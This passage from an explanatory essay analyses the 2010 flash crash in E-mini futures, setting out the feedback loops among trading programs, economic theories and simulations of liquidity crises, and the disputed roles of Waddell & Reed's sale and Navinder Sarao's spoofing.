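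A price limit might have defeated the purpose of the sale, which was to protect the fund against a fall. A program that stopped selling at 1,100 would have left the fund partly unprotected if the market had kept falling. A speed limit is harder to argue against. Capped at 1,000 contracts a minute, the program would have finished at 3:47 p.m., before the stock market closed. The lack of a speed limit was probably expensive for the fund too. The program sold its last 40,000 contracts while the E-mini was below about 1,113. They would have brought in at least $19 million more at the closing price of 1,122.5.

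The percentage rule is generally sensible for an individual trader, because on most days volume is a fair guide to how much a market can absorb. Running it with no other limit that afternoon was careless. The order was exceptionally large, the depth of buy orders in the book had fallen to less than half its early-morning level, and the exchange was publishing the quantities at the ten nearest prices, which anyone could check.

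## How did sensible rules add up to a collapse?

Most of the programs trading on 6 May followed rules that had worked the day before. The trouble came when one program's output became another's input. A single sale could raise the volume figure that set the Sell Algorithm's speed, fill a middleman's inventory, and push the price past the point where another program stopped trading. An effect that adds to its own cause forms a feedback loop. Four such loops can account for much of the collapse, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

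A falling price normally also steadies the market, because it attracts buyers who think the shares are cheap. On 6 May those buyers came late. A pension fund manager may need several minutes to decide that a fall is unjustified, while the fastest programs could buy and resell within a second.

### More volume, more selling

The Sell Algorithm set its speed by the previous minute's volume, which included its own sales. This has little effect if buyers keep their contracts, because each contract sold adds only one to the volume and leads the program to sell 0.09 of a contract more in the next minute. But if middlemen buy the contract and resell it to one another, the program's one sale adds several contracts to the volume. The regulators' summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), describes the program as selling faster when volume rose, even though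 arbitrageurs and buyers who would keep the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

A simplified calculation shows when this becomes dangerous. It is an illustration, and only the 9% comes from the real program. Let B be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the program, and let m be the number of times each contract it sells changes hands, counting the program's own sale. Sales S and total volume V in minute t are then:

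S(t) = 0.09 × V(t−1)

V(t) = B + m × S(t)

If sales settle at a constant level, S = 0.09 × (B + mS), which gives S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m). The table starts from a minute in which 10,000 contracts trade and keeps B at 10,000.

| m | Sales in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | Steady level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 989 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,606 | 1,636 | 1,636 |
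| 10 | 900 | 1,710 | 3,686 | 5,862 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 5,280 | 13,038 | None |

The steady level rises slowly at first and then very fast. Going from one change of hands to five adds about 650 contracts a minute, and going from five to ten adds more than 7,000. Above about 11 changes of hands (1 divided by 0.09), there is no steady level, because every increase in sales leads to a larger increase a minute later. With m at 12, the program would finish selling its 75,000 contracts in the eleventh minute. A program that followed 20% of volume, which Lehalle called a usual instruction, would have no steady level once m reached just 5.

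Nobody has measured m for 6 May, but we can make a rough guess from the trading records. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues put the increase in volume at 14 times the size of the fund's 75,000-contract sale. All fundamental sellers together, including the fund, made net sales of about 194,000 contracts during the fall and recovery, so volume rose by between five and six contracts for each one they sold. At that value the formula gives sales of about 1,750 a minute, less than twice the level for m = 1. Crediting the whole increase to the fund's sale alone would put m above the danger point.

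By this estimate, the volume loop made the selling worse but would not have made it keep accelerating by itself. The figure may have been much higher than this average in the worst seconds, when high-frequency traders were trading largely with one another. The formula also assumes that the program sold faster as volume rose during the fall, which some critics dispute.

### Buyers that become sellers

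Contracts changed hands so often because the middlemen did not keep them for long. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that on ordinary days the HFTs as a group sold off about 0.5% of their holdings each second, a rate that halves a position in about 140 seconds. The market makers took about 175 seconds to halve a position on the three days before the crash, but only about 90 seconds on 6 May. So when a middleman buys contracts, the market still needs someone to buy and hold them a few minutes later.

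The arrangement works well if lasting buyers turn up in those few minutes, but on 6 May too few did. The HFTs accumulated about 3,300 contracts from the first sales, close to the most they ever held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. Those net sales mattered, though small relative to total trading, because the HFTs had gone from taking nearly 400 contracts a minute off the market to adding about 500 a minute to it. The swing of almost 900 a minute was about a third of the Sell Algorithm's average rate up to the trading pause.

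This could happen without the HFTs panicking or changing strategy. A firm that follows the rule "buy, but never hold more than this" stops buying when its inventory is full, and sells when it wants room again. Its selling lowers the price and fills the next middleman's inventory, and that middleman soon wants to sell too. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, the HFTs' combined position changed by only one contract for every 135 they traded.

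Kirilenko and colleagues also proposed a slower version of this loop, in which market makers hold smaller inventories to protect themselves from losses to quote sniping. A sudden imbalance then exceeds what they are willing to hold, and they will buy only at lower prices. Faster price moves give snipers more opportunities, and the more cautious market makers leave. The economists could not estimate how much sniping cost market makers, because the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after they published their first results. Market makers did respond differently to price falls during the crash, which fits this account but could have other explanations.

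### Room for 6,000 contracts

The middlemen's limits mattered only because the imbalance was large. Kirilenko and colleagues found that HFTs and market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. That was more than enough for a normal afternoon. The regulators found that net selling by fundamental sellers during the thirteen minutes of the fall was about 15 times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days, and net buying by fundamental buyers was about 10 times. Working backwards, the usual gap between the two was probably no more than about 1,000 contracts.

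During the fall on 6 May, fundamental sellers sold about 83,600 more contracts than they bought, while fundamental buyers bought about 49,700 more than they sold. That left an excess of 33,944 contracts for sale, or about 2,500 a minute. The middlemen could have absorbed the excess at that rate for less than two and a half minutes, even if they had started with empty inventories and filled them completely.

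The figure of 6,000 is the most the middlemen held, though they may have been able to hold more. But they had every chance to buy more on 6 May, at prices that soon turned out to be bargains, and the fact that they did not is good evidence of a real limit.

Every contract sold has a buyer, so somebody had to buy the rest. Too few people were willing to do so at the old price. Opportunistic traders bought 221,236 contracts during the fall and sold 189,790, and their net purchase of 31,446 covered more than nine tenths of the gap.

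The recovery supports this reading. After the pause, fundamental sellers sold another 110,177 contracts net, more than during the fall, but fundamental buyers bought 110,369 net, which closed the gap. Sellers had slowed by about a fifth, from roughly 6,200 contracts a minute to 4,900, while buyers had sped up by a third, from about 3,700 to 4,900.

The economists sorted trading accounts by their end-of-day positions, so they would have counted a fund that bought during the fall and sold in the recovery as an opportunistic trader. The true shortage of willing buyers during the fall may therefore have been somewhat smaller than 33,944.

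### From futures to shares and back

Many of these opportunistic traders were probably arbitrageurs. If all 31,446 contracts had been bought for arbitrage, the buyers would also have sold about $1.7 billion of SPY and company shares. At 2:30, standing buy orders for SPY totaled about $220 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because new orders arrive all the time and arbitrageurs could also sell the individual shares in the index. But they do show that the share market was absorbing a lot of selling that had started in the futures market.

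By 2:45:28, buy orders for SPY had shrunk to about 600,000 shares, equivalent to 1,200 E-mini contracts and about a quarter of the morning's depth. In the four and a half minutes before the pause, SPY fell more than 6%, slightly more than the E-mini.

So far, selling has only spread from the futures market to shares. The process becomes a loop when the fall in share prices lowers bids for futures. Suppose SPY trades at the equivalent of 1,100 while the E-mini has fallen to 1,095, and arbitrage brings both to 1,097. A market maker who would have paid 1,099 for the E-mini, based on SPY's earlier price, now bids only 1,096. The Sell Algorithm's next sales start from that lower bid, the E-mini again becomes cheaper than SPY, and arbitrageurs sell more SPY. In deep markets each round is much smaller than the last and the process soon dies out, but in thin markets it fades more slowly, if at all.

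Lost liquidity can spread between markets, as lost value can. In a model Giovanni Cespa and Thierry Foucault published in 2014, dealers in one asset use the price of another to judge what their own is worth. When trading in the second asset thins, its price jumps around and becomes less informative. Dealers in the first asset become less certain and offer to trade less, which makes that asset's price less informative too. A small loss of liquidity in one market can therefore become a large loss in both. The E-mini and SPY fit this model about as closely as real markets can, since traders in each constantly use the other's price.

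Some arbitrageurs stepped back when the trade became too risky. They stopped passing the fall on to shares, but the E-mini also lost its main source of extra buyers. The regulators' staffs thought the final plunge, 1.7% in fifteen seconds, might show that arbitrageurs and fundamental buyers were by then unable or unwilling to buy enough.

### Falling prices and missing bids

The programs that paused after a large price move created the last of the four loops. For example, five firms might be bidding for a share, each set to pause at a different total fall in its price, from 1% for the first firm to 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% for the others. Equal sell orders arrive one after another. Each lowers the price by 1% when all five firms are bidding, and by proportionally more when fewer are.

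| Order | Firms bidding | Fall from this order | Total fall | Firms that then pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25% | 2.25% | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.67% | 3.92% | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.50% | 6.42% | 2 |

With the pauses, the four orders lower the price by 6.4% instead of 4%, and the fifth can trade only against stub quotes instead of bids from five firms. Giving all the firms the same threshold wouldn't remove the problem. If each paused at 5%, the first five orders would lower the price no more than they would without pauses, but then all the firms would stop bidding at once.

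Real firms had more choices than this. According to the summary in MarketWatch, some widened their spreads, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but because volume had risen nearly tenfold, they could keep up with only some of their usual shares. When a firm dropped a share for this reason, that share lost a bidder even if nothing was wrong with its price or data.

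Doubts about data also made the collapse worse. When a program stops trading because prices look wrong, fewer serious bids remain, so the next price looks even more wrong. The SEC and CFTC staffs did not believe that delays in market data were the main cause of the crash, but suspecting the data was enough to make a firm withdraw.

There is also evidence of this loop in ordinary trading. In *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019), Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen show from market data that liquidity tends to shrink after prices have been volatile or have moved steadily in one direction. They then added this response to a simplified model of an order book. The book remained stable until the response passed a critical strength, beyond which liquidity crises arose.

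The pauses in share trading can explain at most part of the E-mini's fall, because the crisis in individual shares began only when the E-mini was nearly at its lowest point. Withdrawals within the E-mini are a more likely cause, since some of its most active accounts stopped trading between 2:42 and 2:45. For individual shares and exchange-traded funds, withdrawal is probably the most important of the four loops. It explains how a fund could trade at 15 cents while most of the shares it held were rising.

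### Theories of a market without buyers

Before 2010, economists had already explained how a market could run out of buyers without any bad news. *Liquidity and Market Crashes* (Huang and Wang, 2009) starts from the cost of being constantly present in a market. Traders have to watch prices, keep capital ready and maintain systems, so many potential traders stay away until they have a strong reason to trade.

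Huang and Wang show why this keeps more buyers away than sellers. Suppose that two groups of investors hold 100 shares each, and a change in their other affairs leaves the first group wanting 80 and the second wanting 120. If everybody is in the market, the first group sells 20 shares to the second and the price need not move. But investors who aren't always in the market carry risks they can't trade away, so both groups want fewer shares, say five fewer. The first group now wants to sell 25 and the second wants to buy only 15. If coming to the market is worthwhile only for a trade of more than 20 shares, only the sellers come.

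The model also explains why the selling arrives all at once. People don't find it worthwhile to trade until the changes in their affairs are large enough. Then many sellers arrive together with a lot to sell, and the price drops suddenly even though nothing has changed for the market as a whole.

Kirilenko and colleagues take the model to show that market makers rationally keep too little capacity. That goes a little beyond the model, at least in its 2008 version, where Huang and Wang assume that market makers are always present at no cost and that other traders stay away. The wider point still holds. In a companion paper, *Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare* (2008), Huang and Wang find that market forces fail to supply liquidity efficiently when constant presence is costly. A firm that kept room for 75,000 contracts would pay for it every day, and much of the benefit on a day like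 6 May would go to others.

The speed of the recovery fits the theory less well. Huang and Wang are describing crashes like the one in 1987, after which new money took months to arrive. On 6 May buyers came back within minutes, so whatever had kept them away must have been quick to overcome, such as the need to check a price.

*Liquidity and Financial Market Runs* (Bernardo and Welch, 2004) offers an explanation that resembles a bank run, in which the fear of a run is enough to cause one. Suppose a share is worth $100. If everybody rushes to sell, the sellers get $95 on average, and the price then stays at $90 until it recovers. An investor who holds on will eventually have $100, but will get only $90 if forced to sell before the price recovers. If the chance of a forced sale is above one half, it is better to join the rush. If nobody else is rushing, there is no reason to sell, because even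 a forced seller would get about $100.

A pension fund would very rarely face a one-in-two chance of having to sell within minutes, but an HFT that usually halves its holdings every 140 seconds is almost certain to sell soon. The theory therefore fits these fast middlemen better than the long-term investors it seems to describe. Trading records can't show whether any firm sold because it expected others to sell. The four loops don't depend on such expectations, because a program with a simple inventory limit adds to the selling whether or not anyone designed it to anticipate a run.

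In most markets, people trade less when trading becomes expensive, but Cespa and Vives (2023) describe conditions in which they demand more liquidity as it becomes scarcer, so that a small shortage turns into a rout. This is more likely when traders know little about the orders reaching the market. The business school IESE explains that some investors come to the market because they need to hedge, and others who arrive later could take the other side if they understood why the first group was selling. If the later investors can't tell, they become cautious or speculate in less helpful ways.

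At 2:44 p.m., a potential E-mini buyer could not tell from the order book why others were selling. The selling might have come from a fund hedging its portfolio, in which case buying was a good idea, or from people who knew something terrible.

### Simulated crashes

Theories can show that a crash is possible, but they usually leave out the details of an order book, so researchers have simulated markets in which many artificial traders follow simple rules. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 high-frequency traders. The slow traders trade every 10 to 40 minutes and switch between following the trend and betting on a return to fundamental value, depending on which has been more profitable. Each high-frequency trader acts only when the last price change exceeds its own threshold. It then places an order to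 buy or sell, with equal probability, at a price close to the best available, and cancels whatever has not traded by the end of the minute.

Jacob Leal and colleagues simulated this market 50 times, for 1,200 simulated minutes each time, and counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and recovered within half an hour. Each run had 8.8 crashes on average. When they removed the high-frequency traders, there were no crashes, and price volatility fell by three quarters.

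The crashes are surprising because the high-frequency traders choose at random, with equal odds, whether to buy or sell. Crashes can still happen because so few of these traders are active at a time. If five are active, the chance that at least four sell is 19%. If fifty are active, the chance that at least forty sell is about one in 84,000. After a quiet spell, only a few traders have thresholds low enough to activate them, and every so often nearly all of them are selling when the spread is already wide. The resulting price drop activates many more traders, whose orders split evenly between buying and selling, and the market recovers.

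Jacob Leal and colleagues also varied how long the high-frequency traders left their orders in the book.

| Minutes before cancellation | Crashes per run | Average length in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 |

Crashes became rarer when orders stayed in the book longer, but the crashes that did happen tended to last longer, because old orders at low prices slowed the recovery. A rule against rapid cancellation would have both effects, at least in this market.

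The artificial market is far more fragile than the real one. Twelve hundred minutes is about three trading days, so the artificial market crashes nearly three times a day. Its high-frequency traders also differ from the slow ones in what activates them, how they choose prices and how soon they cancel, so comparing the market with and without them does not show that speed alone is to blame.

Roy Hayes, Mark Paddrik and colleagues modelled the E-mini more directly, building a simulation of it in 2012 to study the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the simulated data, calibrated on the real market, confirmed their method of identifying HFTs. This supports the description of who was trading but doesn't explain why the price collapsed.

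Novotny (2026) uses the most recent of these models, in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III*, to study what makes a market fragile. Some of the simulated traders place their orders partly around an estimate of fundamental value, whose weight Novotny calls the anchor, and partly around the current price. Others include trend followers and investors who hold shares with borrowed money. With leverage of 8, an investor puts up $12.50 to hold $100 of shares. If the lender requires the investor's stake to be at least 10% of the shares' value, a 2.8% fall in the price forces a sale. That sale lowers the price further and may force another, much as stop-loss orders do.

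With a full anchor, the market stayed calm even at this leverage, and no holder had to sell. With no anchor, one side of the order book was empty about two thirds of the time, even though Novotny introduced no outside shock. Leverage caused crises only when the anchor was very weak and roughly 15% to 30% of orders followed the trend. These crises became gradually more likely as the anchor weakened, whereas Fosset and colleagues found a sharp boundary.

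Novotny also reports that the withdrawal of market makers thinned the order book in his market but did not start a crisis by itself. A 2018 Bank of England simulation, which he considers the strongest of its kind, produces flash episodes when fast traders withdraw. Whether withdrawal alone is enough seems to depend on what else the modeller includes, especially whether any traders still buy because the price is below value.

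Somebody evidently did on 6 May. Novotny ran one test in which a burst of outside selling hit a fully anchored market, and the price returned to its old level once the burst ended. The E-mini recovered even while the Sell Algorithm was still selling, which looks more like this test than like his self-sustaining collapses.

Simulations of this kind can prove that a set of simple rules can cause a crash without bad news, a typing error or a conspiracy, so a large effect doesn't need an equally dramatic cause. They can't prove that the same rules caused the crash of 6 May, because very different rules can produce similar price charts. The trading behind the chart has to match as well. In the crashes that Jacob Leal and colleagues simulated, nearly all the high-frequency traders are selling, and the slow traders are buying from them. In the E-mini, the slow traders had 33,944 more contracts to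 sell than to buy, and the high-frequency traders ended up trading them among themselves.

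## Did one seller or one manipulator cause the crash?

Feedback loops explain how selling could grow, but something had to start it, and US authorities have blamed two traders. In 2010 the regulators' staffs pointed to the owner of the Sell Algorithm, Waddell & Reed, without naming it. In 2015 the CFTC and the Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of filling the E-mini's order book with false orders. If either caused the crash alone, the way ordinary programs combined does not explain it.

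"Cause" here can mean a trigger, which starts the collapse at a particular moment; a necessary condition, without which the crash would not have happened; or an amplifier, which makes the fall larger once it has begun. The same event can play more than one of these roles, and much of the dispute over 6 May comes from people arguing about different ones.

### The case against Waddell & Reed

The regulators called the fund's sale the main trigger. FOW reported that no other trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in a single day that year. The timing also fits, since the sale began at 2:32 p.m. and the steep fall began about nine minutes later. *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?* (Barr, 2010) reports that Waddell & Reed had already said in May that it was just hedging against falling share prices. That is a good answer to a charge of bad motives, but a hedge can push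 prices down as hard as any other sale.

CME Group defended the sale, pointing out that the program made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest part of the fall and sold more than half of its contracts during the rally.

The 5% figure understates the program's role, because the total includes all the contracts that high-frequency traders were passing among themselves. It makes more sense to compare the program with fundamental sellers, the traders who sold and did not buy back. They sold about 83,600 contracts net during the fall, and the program accounted for about 35,000 of those, or 42%. That was slightly more than the 33,944 contracts by which fundamental selling exceeded fundamental buying. Without the sale, and with everything else unchanged, fundamental buying would have roughly matched fundamental selling. Some of those buyers came only because the price had dropped, so there would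 have been less buying too. Even so, the sale seems to have been necessary for a fall of anything like that depth.

CME Group's point about the rally is stronger. Heavy selling by one fund was evidently not enough to bring the market down when buyers were present. This is evidence against the sale as a complete explanation, though the sale could still have triggered the crash.

Nanex went further and denied that the sale was the trigger. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* quotes it as saying that the fund's trades were away from the "ignition point" of the collapse. Nanex based its claim that the program only placed waiting orders on matching 6,438 of the fund's trades to the exchange's records. Menkveld and Yueshen, using data from Waddell & Reed itself, found instead that half were market orders.

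This disagreement matters less than both sides seem to think. Suppose buyers arrive wanting 1,000 contracts at the asking price, and the program's waiting offers fill 400 of them. Other sellers are left with 400 contracts they would otherwise have sold, and some of them will cut their price. A waiting order therefore uses up buyers too, though it pushes the market down more gently and less visibly than a market order does.

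### How far should a $4 billion sale move the market?

By the usual reasoning, the sale should have lowered prices by only about 0.03%, because the contracts represented about $4.4 billion at the previous day's close, or 0.03% of the value of all US shares.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that this reasoning fails in very active markets. (Kyle was also one of Kirilenko's co-authors.) They measure time in each market by its pace of trading instead of by the clock, and calculate that this "business time" passes about 225 times faster in the stock market as a whole than in a less liquid individual share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures therefore resembles selling 5% of the volume in such a share every day for 225 days, which would probably push its price down.

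For small falls, their formula is approximately:

Fall ≈ 0.05% × (V / $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ / 2%)^(4/3) × (Q / 1% of V)

Here V is the average daily value traded, σ is the typical daily price movement, and Q is the size of the sale. The first bracket uses 2005 dollars. The 0.05% is the effect of selling 1% of a day's volume in a benchmark share that trades $40 million a day and typically moves 2%. Kyle and Obizhaeva fitted the formula to about 400,000 orders in US shares that institutions placed from 2001 to 2005 when moving whole portfolios.

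In the month before the crash, E-minis and shares together traded about $293 billion a day, σ was 1.07%, and the fund's sale was 1.49% of daily volume. The formula gives a price decline of 0.05% × 18.75 × 0.434 × 1.49, or about 0.61%. That is twenty times the conventional estimate but only an eighth of the actual decline. Kyle and Obizhaeva made the same calculation for four other crashes in which the amount sold later became public.

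| Crash | Actual fall | Predicted by the formula | Conventional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | 25% | 46.4% | 1.36% |
| October 1987 | 32% | 16.8% | 0.63% |
| George Soros's futures sale, 22 October 1987 | 22% | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 0.43% |
| 6 May 2010 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

The formula is much more accurate than the conventional estimate every time, but its prediction for 6 May is its least accurate. Other assumptions about volume, volatility and how closely the two markets are connected give predictions between 0.44% and 2.91%, all too small.

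Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that the missing factor is speed. The formula does not account for how quickly a sale takes place, and it underestimates price falls most in the two crashes where prices fell and recovered within minutes. Two earlier E-mini sales of similar size had taken five and six hours, so the sale on 6 May was about fifteen times faster. In a related model of theirs, the temporary part of a price fall is proportional to the speed of selling. Fifteen times the predicted 0.61% is about 9%, more than the actual fall.

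That model also offers a reason for the rebound. Traders take very fast selling as a sign that somebody has terrible news, so the price collapses as soon as they detect it. When no news arrives, the price recovers, even if the seller is still selling. The E-mini's price followed a similar path.

The factor of fifteen is crude, and Kyle and Obizhaeva call this part of their discussion speculative. It is the best numerical case for blaming the fund alone, but it depends on other traders' programs too. At ordinary volume, the fund's program would have taken about seven times as long, and much of the extra volume that day came from middlemen trading with one another.

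### Sarao's false orders

Navinder Sarao traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, according to Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). Yet on 4 May 2010 he had the fifth-highest volume in the E-mini, with 130,030 contracts, and made $876,823.

Those figures come from the settlement of the civil case against him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois also described his spoofing in its *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016). Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. His main program placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, starting three or four ticks above the best ask, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade against them. When the market moved, the program moved the orders to keep them the same distance away. A typical set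 totalled about 2,000 contracts, worth nearly $129 million. Of the 19,888 orders the program placed over the years, only 90 traded even in part.

An order can affect the price without being filled because many people and programs compare the amounts of buy and sell orders in the book. When they see far more for sale than buyers want, they expect the price to fall, so they sell or lower their bids. Sarao could then buy at a lower price with genuine orders. The District Court found that his genuine trades were at least 1.7 times as profitable per contract when the false orders were in place, and that the price dropped by more than one tick, on average, while the program was running. That average may overstate or understate the program's effect, since Sarao chose when to switch it on. For comparison, the E-mini fell 228 ticks between 2:40 and its low on 6 May.

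British police arrested Sarao in April 2015 at the request of the Department of Justice. The CFTC (2015) announced its civil case the same day. It alleged that he had used the layering program on more than 400 trading days, and that on 6 May he ran it continuously for over two hours immediately before the steep fall, with close to $200 million of orders. It claimed only that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and that the imbalance contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. Both claims could be true even if he contributed very little to the crash itself.

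Sarao originally faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. His civil settlement included more than $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban (CFTC, 2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had spent in a London jail (Bloomberg News, *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing*, 2020). Prosecutors had asked for no more jail time, citing his autism diagnosis and his help with other cases.

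Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he was spoofing, but it establishes much less about the crash. In the civil case he admitted all the CFTC's allegations, including that he had successfully manipulated the E-mini on 6 May, but he did so to avoid a trial, and the settlement forbids him to deny them in public. No court heard the evidence for and against the claim that he caused the crash. His admission of manipulation doesn't imply that he did, because moving a price by a few ticks is enough to count as manipulation.

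### Do orders deep in the book move prices?

The CFTC's claim depends on whether orders several ticks away from the best price affect trading. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested this in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), using a millisecond record of all ten visible price levels on each side of the E-mini's order book. Most earlier researchers had used only data on completed trades, which leave out the orders Sarao cancelled.

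The record contains traces of something like Sarao's program. On the afternoon of 6 May, buy and sell orders were fairly balanced at the four best price levels, but sell orders far outnumbered buy orders further away. In the half hour before the crash, the overall imbalance was well above its usual level. According to the CFTC's complaint, quoted by Aldrich and his co-authors, Sarao's orders for a time made up 20–29% of the selling side and were nearly equal to the entire buying side.

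They then compared the excess of sell orders over buy orders with the price change in the next five seconds, using 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the fourth to seventh price levels, a typical set of Sarao's orders according to prosecutors, was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, and the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the trading pause. The effect was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May. With a second method, which allowed orders, trades and prices to influence one another for about two minutes, the estimated effect was never more than about 0.02 basis points.

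These effects were measured over seconds or minutes, but Sarao's orders were in the book for more than two hours. A rough upper guess for their total effect is about 0.3%, assuming that the whole effect recurred every five seconds for two hours and that his orders were 50% larger than usual. That might have mattered a little in a nervous market, but it is about a seventeenth of the size of the crash.

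More seriously, an average over mostly ordinary days is weak evidence about a market that is running out of buyers. A false order that has no effect on an ordinary day might cause the last few market makers to leave such a market. Aldrich and his co-authors accept that nobody can now disprove that some programs read the deep part of the order book and withdrew because of what they found, but they consider it unlikely. In UC Santa Cruz's article *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'*, Aldrich calls the spoofing allegations "100 percent correct" but denies that spoofing caused the crash.

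Sarao's orders are particularly unlikely to have triggered the crash. They had been in the order book for two hours when the collapse began, and he placed similar orders on many other days, most of them after the crash, without anything comparable happening. At most, they helped weaken the market beforehand.

### A crash without a spoofer

Aldrich and his co-authors built a simple simulated market to show that the regulators' original explanation could work without Sarao. It has two high-frequency traders and a third agent that represents everyone else. Each time this third agent acts, it has a 40% chance of trading one contract immediately and a 60% chance of adding an order to the book, and it is equally likely to buy or sell.

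The high-frequency traders behave the same way until the price has moved at least two ticks in one direction over two steps. If the price has fallen, the next one to act sells to every buyer at the best bid, then offers to sell at that price and to buy one tick lower. This can push the price down again and lead the other trader to do the same, so the two pass contracts back and forth at lower and lower prices. They do the reverse when the price rises.

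Each run of the simulation lasts 100,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of market time, and counts as a crash if the price moves by more than 5%, up or down, within roughly a minute. Aldrich and his co-authors did 100 runs at each level of participation by the third agent. They then repeated the runs with sells making up 54% of the third agent's trades and new orders, to represent the fund's sale.

| Chance that the third agent acts at each step | Crashes with balanced orders | Crashes with extra selling |
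|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 81% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

Extra selling makes a crash more likely at every level shown, by up to 15 percentage points. Losing ordinary traders has a much larger effect. When the third agent's participation drops from 80% to 60%, the share of runs that crash rises from zero to nearly half, even with no large seller. In this market, the large sale is neither necessary nor sufficient for a crash.

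The simulation is weak evidence about real high-frequency traders, because its rule for them practically guarantees a crash once few other traders are active. The simulated high-frequency traders have no inventory limits, for example, and follow any two-tick move. The researchers also set the third agent's participation by hand, so the simulation doesn't explain why ordinary traders would leave. It also doesn't test Sarao's influence, because its traders ignore orders deep in the book.

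Trading on 9 August 2011 gives some support to the idea that bad conditions alone were not enough to cause the crash. The E-mini had its highest message traffic up to the time of the study that day, and for much of the afternoon its price followed a path similar to that of 6 May 2010, but trading stayed orderly. Something made a difference on 6 May, and the fund's sale is the best of the known candidates.

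### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, focus less on who was selling than on where the buyers were. They propose that cross-market arbitrage broke down. As Menkveld explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, arbitrage normally connects a large seller in one market to buyers in all of them. When it stops, the seller has only the local buyers, and the price has to fall further to attract enough of them.

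Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27 p.m., one minute before the trading pause. Prices in the two markets did not come back into line until about 2:53:33. Similarly, Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the first individual shares to lose their links across venues were also the first to crash.

The E-mini had already been falling steeply for about three minutes when arbitrage broke down at 2:44:27, so the breakdown amplified the crash but did not trigger it. It could account for much of the last and worst minute of the fall, although Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive".

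Aldrich and his co-authors suggest that arbitrageurs stopped, even though the profits were growing, because they had reached the position limits they had agreed with the firms that guaranteed their trades. An arbitrageur who buys E-minis and sells SPY can soon do the opposite and clear both positions on an ordinary day, when prices move both ways, but both positions keep growing when prices only fall. A communication failure is a less likely explanation, because Aldrich and his co-authors found that SPY orders on Nasdaq kept responding to E-mini price changes within milliseconds right up to the pause.

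This would also explain why the gap between the markets was widest after 2:46:30, when prices were already recovering. For about three minutes, SPY traded at a premium that reached five index points or more. Apparently too few traders had room for the positions needed to close the gap. Nobody has confirmed this from the traders' records, but if it is right, the breakdown was another case of a sensible limit failing when everyone reached it together.

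Waddell & Reed sold most of its contracts after the breakdown began. When the gap between the two markets was widest, the E-mini's asking price was more than 1% below the SPY bid. Yueshen estimates that poor prices cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the sale. He describes the seller as a victim of the crash, though it could also have been a trigger.

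In 2012, Ananth Madhavan attributed the crash to the splitting of share trading among many venues. He measured this fragmentation and found it important in explaining the extreme price movements. It explains the second crisis, in individual shares and funds, much better than the first, in E-mini futures, which all traded on one exchange. Fragmentation may have been necessary for trades at one cent, but it was just as great on 5 May, so it cannot explain why those trades happened on the afternoon of 6 May.

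### What did anyone intend or foresee?

If Sarao contributed to the crash, then not everyone involved was trading honestly. He meant to deceive other traders and lower the price, and he admitted that he had succeeded on 6 May. But he did not need a collapse, because his program made money from small, temporary price movements, and he used it repeatedly for years. Aldrich and his co-authors point out that the government never alleged that he intended such a large disruption.

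They also argue that he could not have foreseen a crash, even if it would not have happened without him. This mattered for his punishment because US sentencing guidelines for fraud count only reasonably foreseeable financial harm. Prices moved far less on all the other days in the government's case, so a crash was not the usual result of his spoofing. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, the judge still insisted on some punishment beyond the time he had already served, for endangering the global economy.

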